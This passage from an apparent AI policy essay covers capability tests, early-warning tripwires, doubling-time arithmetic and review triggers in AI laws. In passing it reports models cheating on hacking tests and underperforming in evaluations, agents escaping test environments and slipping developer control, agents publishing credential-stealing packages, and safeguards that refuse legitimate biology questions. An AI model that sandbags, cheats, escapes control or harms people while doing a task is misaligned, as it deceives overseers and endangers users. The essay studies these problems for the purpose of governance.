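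The range also removes human participants from the experiment, since the model does all the work. In the laboratory, a weak result could mean that the model gave poor advice or that the participant asked poor questions. Once a range exists, it is also cheap to use. At the typical price, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs would have cost about $2,000, roughly a thousandth of the cost of the biology trial. AISI tested a version of the model on November 10–13 and published the results within three weeks.

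But the results were also clear because the Astra models were so far above the threshold. Twelve successes in twelve attempts would be surprising if the true success rate were below about 78%. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts in April, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and AISI hedged its conclusions at the time in much the same way as Anthropic did on biology. Test results are clearest when a model is well below or well above the threshold. Under gradual progress, models pass through the range in between, so a regulator who waits for certainty will get it only after models are well above the threshold.

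Zero Energy also gave little warning that a takeover was close, since GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and the next model always did. AISI's count of completed steps on The Last Ones is a more useful warning. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and independent work. Regulators therefore can't assume that a model lacks this skill because its developer didn't aim for it, and every strong new model needs testing.

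Regulators can learn only part of what they want to know from a test, even when a model takes over the whole network. Zero Energy had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face. The Astra results show that the models can defeat a well-secured network that nobody is watching, but they are weaker evidence about a bank with a security team on duty all night. AISI also has to check how a model succeeded, because it reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

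A different set of tests makes GPT-6 Astra look less formidable. The company Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra improved a great deal but still failed most of the medium and hard challenges and every elite one. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, perhaps by chance or perhaps because people are poor judges of which tasks are difficult for a model. GPT-6 Astra would have stayed below a threshold of solving half of all hard challenges but crossed a threshold of taking over Zero Energy. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and reasonable people could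 disagree about whether one simulated network is enough.

### Tests that run out

A test is saturated when every strong model passes it, and testers now run into this in several fields. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on what the model could do, but could not find one. Mythos 5 still made mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions, and METR thought it probably couldn't fully automate research projects that last several weeks. The tasks were not hard enough to settle that question, so METR relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

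Harder tests help, but they too stop giving a clear signal once models can solve them. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and both of the first two Astra models it tested there solved it. A low score isn't fully reliable either, since a model may underperform in testing.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report illustrates how weaker tests can undermine a safety argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"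 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

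The argument that models are safe because they aren't capable enough to be dangerous gets weaker with each release, and it relies on the kind of test where models are approaching the maximum score. At some point, the case for safety would have to rest on safeguards and training instead, and the reviewers found these unconvincing.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. METR had seen a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. Two well-informed groups therefore agreed about the risk but not about the threshold, which is a problem for any rule that depends on the threshold alone.

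### Acting without an answer

A defender of if-then commitments can reply that they don't need a clear answer, because a commitment could require certain safeguards whenever testers can't rule out a dangerous capability. Karnofsky recommended much the same response to a model that passes a limit test. Anthropic took this approach in May 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI acted without first establishing that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened its security, paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and set up monitoring of all the model's uses as an agent.

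The reply is persuasive when the safeguards are cheap compared with the harm. Suppose a dangerous model with no safeguards would cause $2 billion of expected damage a year. Filters that prevent nearly all of it for $40 million are worth having once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. Withdrawing the model would sacrifice $1 billion a year in benefits, so it is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 50%. If tests leave the chance somewhere between 10% and 40%, filters are justified and withdrawal is not on these numbers, though a somewhat larger estimate of the damage could justify withdrawal too. More expensive safeguards therefore need more precise evidence. This fits Anthropic's experience, since the company managed the third level at reasonable cost and ran into trouble when it considered the higher ones.

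With hindsight, Anthropic may have switched on its third-level safeguards earlier than necessary. The biology trial, which began a month later, found that models of that period, with their classifiers off, gave at most a modest benefit. But the trial was small and covered only novices, and nobody could have known its result in May. If starting early was a mistake, it was a fairly minor one, because the safeguards were affordable.

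The rule's drawbacks grow over time. Once every strong model passes the quick tests, "cannot rule it out" applies to all of them, including harmless ones, so the tests no longer help developers decide which models need safeguards. The safeguards become permanent, and models sometimes refuse legitimate biologists' questions. To relax the safeguards, a developer would need a trial that clears current models, but the models keep changing before such trials finish.

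The trial's co-author at METR suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to calibrate the quick tests, which developers would still run on every model. That seems the most practical way to keep the quick tests accurate, but it assumes that developers can tighten a model's safeguards if a trial shows it is more dangerous than they thought. They can't do that once people have downloaded the model.

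Acting on uncertainty also does little good if the safeguard has gaps. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and had retrospectively raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk. Safeguards need testing as much as models do. They also take time to build, and classifiers of this kind probably took teams of engineers months.

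## How early must a tripwire be set?

A safeguard that takes months to build is only useful if the warning comes months before the danger. A tripwire therefore has to be set below the dangerous level of ability, and further below it if the ability is growing quickly or the response takes a long time.

### The lead-time rule

Suppose an ability doubles every d months, and a working response takes L months from the warning. An ability that is at level h today will be at h × 2^(L/d) when the response is ready. If the response is to arrive just as the ability reaches the dangerous level H, the tripwire has to be at

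h = H / 2^(L/d)

As an example, H could be software tasks that would take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, though nobody has established what length of task is dangerous. If the response takes 24 months and the ability doubles every seven months, there is time for 3.4 doublings, so the tripwire should be set at about 15 hours. If it doubles every four months, there is time for six doublings, and the tripwire should be set at 2.5 hours.

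A tripwire set at half the danger level gives only one doubling time of warning, which is four to seven months in these examples.

### Doubling times and laws

The best-known doubling times come from METR's time horizon for software tasks. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for 2019–2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR made a correction in March that affected its measurements, according to the log on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so these figures may be slightly off.

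Laws take much longer. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a little over 39 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about a year after it was introduced. Both counts begin with a formal proposal, so they leave out the time it took people to agree that a law was needed. For instance, SB 53 followed a vetoed bill on the same subject.

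The table shows where the tripwire belongs for a danger level of 160 hours.

| Time needed to respond | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 84 hours | 61 hours | 39 hours |
| 12 months (SB 53) | 44 hours | 23 hours | 9 hours |
| 24 months | 12 hours | 3.4 hours | 33 minutes |
| 39 months (EU AI Act) | 2.3 hours | 17 minutes | 51 seconds |

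At the middle rate, lawmakers as slow as the EU's would have had to start when models could do 17-minute tasks. Models passed that point between May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o (about five minutes on METR's scale), and February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about an hour). Few politicians would have accepted a 17-minute programming task as a reason to write a law about AI that can work alone for a month. When the formula puts the tripwire as early as 17 minutes or 51 seconds, the only real remedy is to respond faster.

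Very low tripwires also give less warning than the formula implies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, though it rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tripwire at 5 minutes would fire only slightly before one at 30 minutes. The best models crossed this easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so recent doubling times may understate how long doublings will take for long tasks.

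### When the trend is wrong

The formula is very sensitive to the doubling time, which has not been measured precisely. METR gives a 95% range of 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023. With a 24-month response, that range puts the tripwire between 1.4 and 6.9 hours. The choice of test tasks matters about as much. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period and mostly the same models, which would have put the tripwire at 7.5 hours instead of 3.4.

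Errors in the measured time horizon can also make a tripwire fire late. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If true horizons were 2.3 times longer than measured, a tripwire would fire 1.2 doublings late, or about five months at the middle rate. A 10% error in the doubling time would shorten a 24-month warning by only about two and a half months.

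The strongest models are also near the limit of what METR can measure reliably. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. After the correction in March 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66. At a doubling time of 131 days, models were then between 5.5 and 21 months away from 160-hour tasks. That range is too wide to tell whether a legislature that needs a year to act would have had enough time.

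That estimate also surprised Ajeya Cotra, a professional forecaster. On January 14, she had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, which was already above the long-run trend. By early March, she thought her forecast was much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour figure literally (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Naam (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. People have extended METR's trend by converting capability-index scores into task lengths. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, these estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks AI completes in real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The length of tasks AI completes at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

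Cotra and Naam could both be right, because one discusses test results and the other discusses how well they carry over to messier work. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 22 months at the middle rate, so a tripwire on the test scale could fire almost two years before one based on real work. Whether that would be a false alarm depends on the danger. The real-work figures are probably the better guide for running a research programme, which is messy, but breaking into a computer network is much closer to a test.

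### The costs of two mistakes

A regulator who doesn't know which trend to trust can still compare the costs of being wrong. Suppose a needless review costs C, missing a real gap in the rules costs M, and the probability of a gap is p. The expected cost of an unnecessary review is (1 − p) × C, while the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. A review is worth holding when p is greater than

C / (C + M)

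If C is 1 and M is 20, that is 1/21, or just under 5%. The calculation assumes that a review always leads to a repair. If only half of reviews do, a review prevents half as much damage on average, and the figure rises to 1/11, or about 9%.

A needless ban does far more harm than a needless review. If it does as much harm as a missed gap, a ban is justified only when the probability of a gap exceeds 50%. Suppose that probability was 2% before a test. To justify a review, the test result has to be about 2.5 times as likely if there is a gap as if there isn't. To justify a ban, it has to be more than 49 times as likely. Many imperfect tests can meet the standard for a review, but a test as ambiguous as those for biological weapons would rarely meet the standard for a ban.

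The same reasoning helps in choosing a doubling time. A tripwire at 15 hours gives 24 months of warning if the ability doubles every seven months, but less than 14 if it doubles every four. A tripwire at 2.5 hours gives 24 months in the fast case and 42 in the slow one. The regulator risks starting 18 months too soon with the lower tripwire or finishing ten months too late with the higher one. If those mistakes are about as harmful as a needless review and a missed gap, respectively, the lower tripwire is better whenever the fast case is more than 5% likely.

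The drawback of an early tripwire is Collingridge's dilemma again. Reviewers have much less evidence 42 months before the danger, and somebody will probably have to repeat their review.

### Margins that developers use

Many developers already leave a buffer between test results and thresholds, though *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that their safety frameworks differ in the size of this buffer and in how often they call for testing.

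Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, required a full set of tests once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through them. One trigger was a fourfold rise in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra training compute. The other was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic tracked these improvements by elapsed time because it had no good way to measure their effect.

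At the middle METR rate, task length grows 2.6-fold in six months. To be confident that the next six months of progress would not cross a threshold, a developer would therefore need its model to score at least a factor of 2.6 below that threshold.

The policy also had an earlier checkpoint for AI research, when a model could do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks on its own. The full threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. By the checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have stronger security in place or nearly in place, and it would publish an update and begin testing for the full threshold.

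This checkpoint doesn't seem to have been too early. On METR's scale, Claude Opus 4 scored 101 minutes in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 scored 5.3 hours that November. Less than five months later, one of the Anthropic staff surveyed about Mythos Preview thought it could already do that researcher's job. A legislature that started preparing in November could not have been ready by then, though a company could have been.

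Google DeepMind links its margin to its testing schedule. Its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold". A model that crosses this threshold may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. The assessment gives this monitoring half marks because it tracks capabilities but no other signs of risk.

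Such an alert threshold prevents a surprise between tests but leaves no time to respond. If tests are R months apart, an ability may pass the tripwire just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. To cover both that delay and a response time of L months, the tripwire must be set at H / 2^((L + R)/d). With a doubling time d of four months, a company that tests every three months and can respond in one month needs a tripwire at 80 hours. A legislature that relies on tests every six months and takes 24 months to respond needs one at 53 minutes. Any further delay in detection must be added to L + R.

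### Yellow lines below red lines

Chinese researchers proposed a similar margin in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024): a "yellow line" that gives early warning before a model reaches the "red line" marking an extreme risk. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and those above it stricter checks. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI included these lines in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a model near a yellow line needs stronger protection and extra oversight, while crossing a red line can lead to limits on its development or release. One red line is lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological agents.

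Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to 18 models. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biology and chemistry. Once most models are past a yellow line, crossing it is little evidence of whether next year's model is more dangerous than this year's.

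The laboratory bases its yellow lines on threat scenarios, which are specific ways a model could contribute to an unacceptable outcome. This makes the yellow lines easier to connect to real harm than a task length is. But a regulator can't tell from a threat scenario how many months remain before the red line, and would still have to estimate the doubling time and the response time.

Models that anyone can download need a wider margin. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend treating such a model as having crossed a misuse threshold at a lower level of ability than one that stays on its developer's servers. After release, the developer can no longer respond in most of the ways it otherwise could, and the tests have to cover whatever a well-resourced group could later get the model to do by training it further.

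Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change in training data, methods, tools or form of release. Because small increases in risk add up, developers should periodically check whether the trend means the release threshold should change.

The framework also lets the danger level, H, depend on how much harm a society can absorb, so better defences can raise it. Suppose H starts at 160 hours and doubles every year, while the ability doubles every four months. Over 24 months the ability doubles six times and H doubles twice, so the tripwire belongs at 10 hours, compared with 2.5 if H stayed fixed. A regulator should have good evidence that defences will improve before relying on this, because the tripwire will fire too late if they don't.

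### False alarms

The strongest practical objection to early tripwires is that people stop responding to the alarms. Suppose again that the chance of a gap is 2%, and that a test raises the alarm in 80% of cases with a gap and 20% of cases without one. An alarm then means a 7.5% chance of a gap. That is enough to justify a review at the costs above, but about 12 in 13 alarms will be false. Legislators who have sat through several needless reviews may ignore an alarm when there is a gap, especially if the companies involved remind them of the earlier reviews.

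C should include the credibility lost through a needless review. If that loss raises C from 1 to 5, a review is justified only when the probability exceeds 20%, and the same alarm no longer meets that threshold. Early alarms therefore work best when they lead to a response that takes little effort, and when whoever sets them says in advance that most will be false alarms.

More expensive steps can wait for higher tripwires if they are quick to take. With a doubling time of four months, a legislature that needs 24 months to write a law has to start when models reach 2.5 hours. If the law includes a safeguard that takes only three months to switch on, the tripwire for the safeguard can be set at 95 hours, when testers will know much more about what the models can do. If progress stalls between the two tripwires, the legislature will have spent time on a law it did not yet need, but no company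 will have had to switch on the safeguard.

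## How can laws be written so that they are reviewed in time?

Much of the delay between a warning and a new rule is procedural. Someone has to notice the warning, accept that dealing with it is their job, draft a change and get it approved. A law can settle part of this in advance by naming a date, event or measurement that requires someone to review the rule. AI laws already contain several such triggers, but most lead only to a report.

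### Fixed dates

The simplest trigger for a review is a set date. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to report by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this.

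All three definitions determine whom the law covers, so the review focuses on gaps in coverage. The department doesn't have to examine whether the law demands enough of the companies it covers or whether the state can verify what they do. It also doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which left the July attack on Hugging Face outside the reporting duty.

Even if the legislature accepts a recommendation at once, a yearly review can also leave two years between new evidence and a change in the law. Suppose important evidence appears in January 2027, just after the first report. The next report is due in January 2028, and a bill that passes that year would normally take effect in January 2029. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argues that the law lacks both the flexibility to keep up with technical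 change and any way to respond to an emergency.

An unscheduled review was faster. The Governor of California ordered one on September 18, 2026, two months after the attack, citing the hacking incidents and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. State officials consulted four outside experts, and the governor announced their recommendations 61 days later. On December 7, legislators introduced bills that build on those recommendations. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of the bills, AB 1, would lower the compute threshold for frontier models to 10^25 FLOP. The first scheduled review of the definition was not yet due.

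That speed depended on an alarming attack and a governor who wanted to respond. Fixed dates matter most in years that have neither.

The EU's AI Act sets more review dates, but with longer intervals between them. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. This yearly check doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models. The first evaluation of the whole Act is due by August 2029, five years after it entered into force. Later evaluations are due every four years, which is as long as the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT.

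Agencies can also miss their dates. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards at least every five years. The agency finished reviews of its standards for airborne particles in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, each more than five years after the last. It completed the 1997 review only after the American Lung Association sued and a court set a deadline. In 2020 it left the standards unchanged, then tightened the main one less than four years later. A right to sue over a missed deadline may be more useful than a shorter interval that nobody can enforce. SB 53 sets no penalty for a late review.

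### Rules that expire

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces a vote, but not necessarily a careful one. The US Congress attached a sunset clause to 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed on June 1, 2015. The next day, Congress passed a law ending bulk collection. Earlier deadlines had led to little change, but by 2015 Edward Snowden had revealed the programme, so legislators had new information as well as a deadline.

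Sunset clauses are a poor fit for safety rules because, if nobody acts, the protection disappears while AI capability keeps rising. They suit exemptions and permissions better, since inaction then restores the stricter rule.

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that nobody has formally introduced yet, has an expiry date of this safer kind. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years after enactment, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If the federal rules proved too weak, the states would then get their powers back without another vote in Congress. But three years is a long wait, because at METR's middle rate the length of software task that models can do would double about eight times in that period.

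### The power to change a number

A legislature can also let an agency change part of a law. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for instance because training has become more efficient. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. This is much faster than the 39 months the Act itself took.

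The word "necessary" is the weakness, because the Act sets no date by which the Commission must decide whether a change is needed. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, although the compute needed for a given ability has fallen a great deal since 2024. A delegated power makes the threshold easier to change, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to begin.

California has considered letting officials update the definitions in its AI laws. Amendments to SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation (California Assembly, 2025). The final law has no such power. In its analysis of the final version, the Assembly says only that the Department of Technology may offer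 the legislature guidance on whom the law should cover.

Lawmakers can also reduce the need for updates by putting less detail into the law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Several other states seem to agree, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the existing laws. But even a transparency law has to define who must report and what counts as an incident, and these definitions caused trouble in California.

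### What happens to an incident report

Incident reports could trigger a review whenever something goes wrong, without waiting for a scheduled date. The main laws differ in how quickly a developer must report an incident, but all of them contain few rules about what must happen after a report.

| Law | Deadline for the developer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state reviews each report and sends the legislature and governor a yearly anonymised summary |
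| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new state office publishes a yearly report |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay", which the code of practice turns into 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office can investigate, but no particular response is compulsory |

Under California's SB 53, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. The office may pass them to other agencies, but no number or kind of incidents triggers a review of the law. The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year, but the emergency office doesn't have to share the reports with it. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort and prioritise incident information.

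The reports may not contain much. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that a developer need only give the date, explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident, describe it briefly and state whether the model was in internal use. Under SB 53, the emergency office can't demand a technical investigation or a follow-up, or warn other developers who might have the same flaw. A large developer can also reveal less in its quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use by assessing those risks less thoroughly. The duty to report incidents applies only to those that involve a frontier model, and it is not publicly known whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the July attack used enough compute to count as one.

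European regulators received a report of the July attack, though LawAI thinks this was partly luck. Lawmakers wrote the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems with a specific purpose and never adapted it to general-purpose models. The only part that might fit the attack is "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding law.

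The main model involved in the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on July 9, while the incident was under way. If only internal models had taken part, the Act might not have applied, and the attack might have gone unreported.

OpenAI did not report another incident, in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI has publicly asked for common reporting standards, but the public record shows that it reported only one of the three incidents to EU regulators.

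LawAI's main remedy is to define incidents as observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone is hurt. This seems right, because a developer can tell whether an agent left its test environment much more easily than whether the escape "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", the standard SB 53 currently uses. LawAI would also let the emergency office add new categories of incident by regulation. It would require companies to have reasonable ways of detecting incidents, because otherwise they could report fewer by not looking for them.

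A broader definition would produce many more reports. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and a small office could not investigate every such event. A legislature could avoid this by requiring a review after a set number of incidents. For example, the law could require the state to reconsider its rules on test environments after three escapes of the same type in six months, counted across all developers. Officials would then need to check each report only quickly, and would not have to decide whether one more escape was alarming enough to justify a review.

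### Checks that developers schedule themselves

Some triggers apply to a developer's own safety documents. SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The framework must also describe any criteria the company has for updating it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, is more detailed. Developers run light tests at trigger points they choose in advance, which can depend on elapsed time, training compute, the stage of development or access to new tools. They review their frameworks every year, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. With some exceptions, they must also update their reports to the AI Office at least every six months for their most capable models on the market.

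The most useful provision requires the developer's report to list the foreseeable conditions under which the argument that a model is safe enough to release would no longer hold. For instance, if the argument depends on the model being unable to work unaided for more than a day, better scaffolding could undermine it without any change to the model. The developer would then have to update its assessment. This addresses improvements in a finished model's capability after release, which a single test before launch would miss.

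The drawback is that the developer picks the trigger points and judges whether its argument has been "materially" undermined. A company with a new model to sell has an incentive to decide that it hasn't.

### Planning for assumptions to fail

Other fields have worked on this problem for longer. In the early 1990s James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and pick out those that could plausibly fail within the plan's lifetime. For each one, they choose signposts, events that would show it was failing. They also prepare actions that make failure less likely or less damaging.

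A legislator could do the same for SB 53. The law assumes, among other things, that the most dangerous models take more than 10^26 FLOP to train, that companies with over $500 million in revenue are the ones that need the strictest duties, and that developers notice when they lose control of a model. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less compute than that, which casts doubt on the first assumption. If California's allegations are true, the July attack disproved the third. Legislators could have set signposts for both from the start. For the first assumption, one signpost could have been the first frontier-level model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

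In a 2010 paper, McCray, Oye and Petersen surveyed American health, safety and environmental rules for what they called planned adaptation, in which a programme both takes steps to produce new knowledge and revises its rules in light of it. They found few examples. One was the regulation of airborne particles after 1997, when Congress funded research to inform the next review. That review was still late, but the agency had much better evidence by then. SB 53 is unusual in providing for both, though its steps to produce knowledge are only weakly connected to its process for revising rules.

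In 2013, Haasnoot and colleagues extended the idea with dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method they developed for managing water in the Netherlands. They identify the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal, which they call its tipping point. They then map which measures could follow, so that an early choice doesn't rule out a later one. The speed of change affects only when a measure reaches its tipping point. A dyke built for half a metre of sea-level rise reaches it at half a metre, whether that happens in 2060 or 2100.

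Under Thames Estuary 2100, London's plan for tidal flooding, officials track ten indicators and carry out an interim review every five years and a full one every ten. The 2023 update brought the deadline for raising some of the defences forward by 15 years, to 2050. So this kind of review can change a plan well before the danger arrives.

An AI version of the Thames plan might start with published safety frameworks, add compulsory outside testing at one level of capability and require a licence at a higher one. The legislature would debate all these steps at once, without time pressure, and later steps would then take less time. But AI regulators have only months to respond, while the Thames planners have decades. The planners can also measure the water directly, whereas regulators rely on tests, and even the best of these keep becoming too easy.

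The shorter timescale calls for more frequent reviews. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) recommends that government bodies using AI review their arrangements every three or six months. Under the proposal, stricter controls would also take effect automatically when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appeared. Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested it.

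### When an approval stops being valid

Aviation has precise rules on when an old approval still counts. Engineers use software tools to build and check flight software, and the DO-330 standard governs how these tools qualify for that use. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes three cases. When nothing has changed, the approval stands. When only the tool's surroundings have changed, such as the computer it runs on, the approval stands if the applicant shows that the new surroundings are equivalent. When the tool itself has changed, an analysis determines which parts need approval again.

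The test is whether a change, large or small, affects the link between the tool's output and the safety goals that the output is supposed to meet. This rule works well for gradual progress because a long series of minor updates can break that link as surely as one large update.

Zietsman wants documents that govern AI systems to carry similar limits. Each would state the events that end its validity, a date after which someone must check it anyway, and who is responsible for starting the check. He mainly means a company's own documents, such as the standing instructions it gives an AI agent, and he promotes his own framework for scoring them. Zietsman finds no AI instrument that requires this, but the EU code comes close with its list of conditions under which a safety argument fails. American regulation of medical AI also comes close, since it lets manufacturers specify in advance how a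 product may change and what performance would require a new application.

The aviation default would work badly for a statute. If SB 53 lapsed whenever AI changed significantly, California would have been without it for most of 2026. The default works much better for permissions. A developer's approval to release a model, or its finding that a model is safe for internal use, could lapse when the model gains new tools or a much larger token budget. The law would stay in force, and the developer would have to repeat the assessment.

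### Waiting until compliance is cheap

A trigger can also delay a rule until compliance costs less. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI to take over many of the tasks that make regulation expensive, such as preparing documents and checking records. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI tools can largely automate compliance with it. They add that this would ease the worry that regulation favours large firms, which can afford compliance staff more easily than start-ups can.

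A rule that takes effect only when compliance is cheap could help break a political deadlock, because opponents who object mainly to the cost would have less reason to vote against it. Such a rule also partly suits gradual progress, since the general improvements that make models more dangerous also make them better at compliance paperwork.

However, a model might be able to break into a bank before any model can reliably audit the developer's safeguards. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* also accepts that some compliance costs may never fall much. The eight-week biology trial, for instance, needed people in a laboratory, and automating the paperwork would not have made it quick. An automatability trigger therefore suits routine duties better than urgent ones. A legislature that used one for a safety rule should also set a date by which the rule takes effect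 even if compliance is still expensive.

### California's SB 27

The most ambitious proposal so far is SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026. From April 1, 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research and make them wait before using a new model in that research. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum amount of computing for safety work. According to Mowshowitz, the government would decide how the limits change over time.

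Unlike the EU's power over its compute threshold, this power comes with a source of evidence. Developers would regularly publish reports on their models' capabilities, how they allocate their compute, and how much their staff think AI speeds up their work. A regulator might then notice a change in the pace of progress before it appeared in any released model.

The bill's cap and waiting period are both still blank. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it but list serious problems. Both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so companies could do their research with smaller models, which keep getting better. Each developer could choose how to measure its computing power. Independent checks of the reports would start in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Until then, the state would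 adjust limits using figures that nobody outside the companies had verified.

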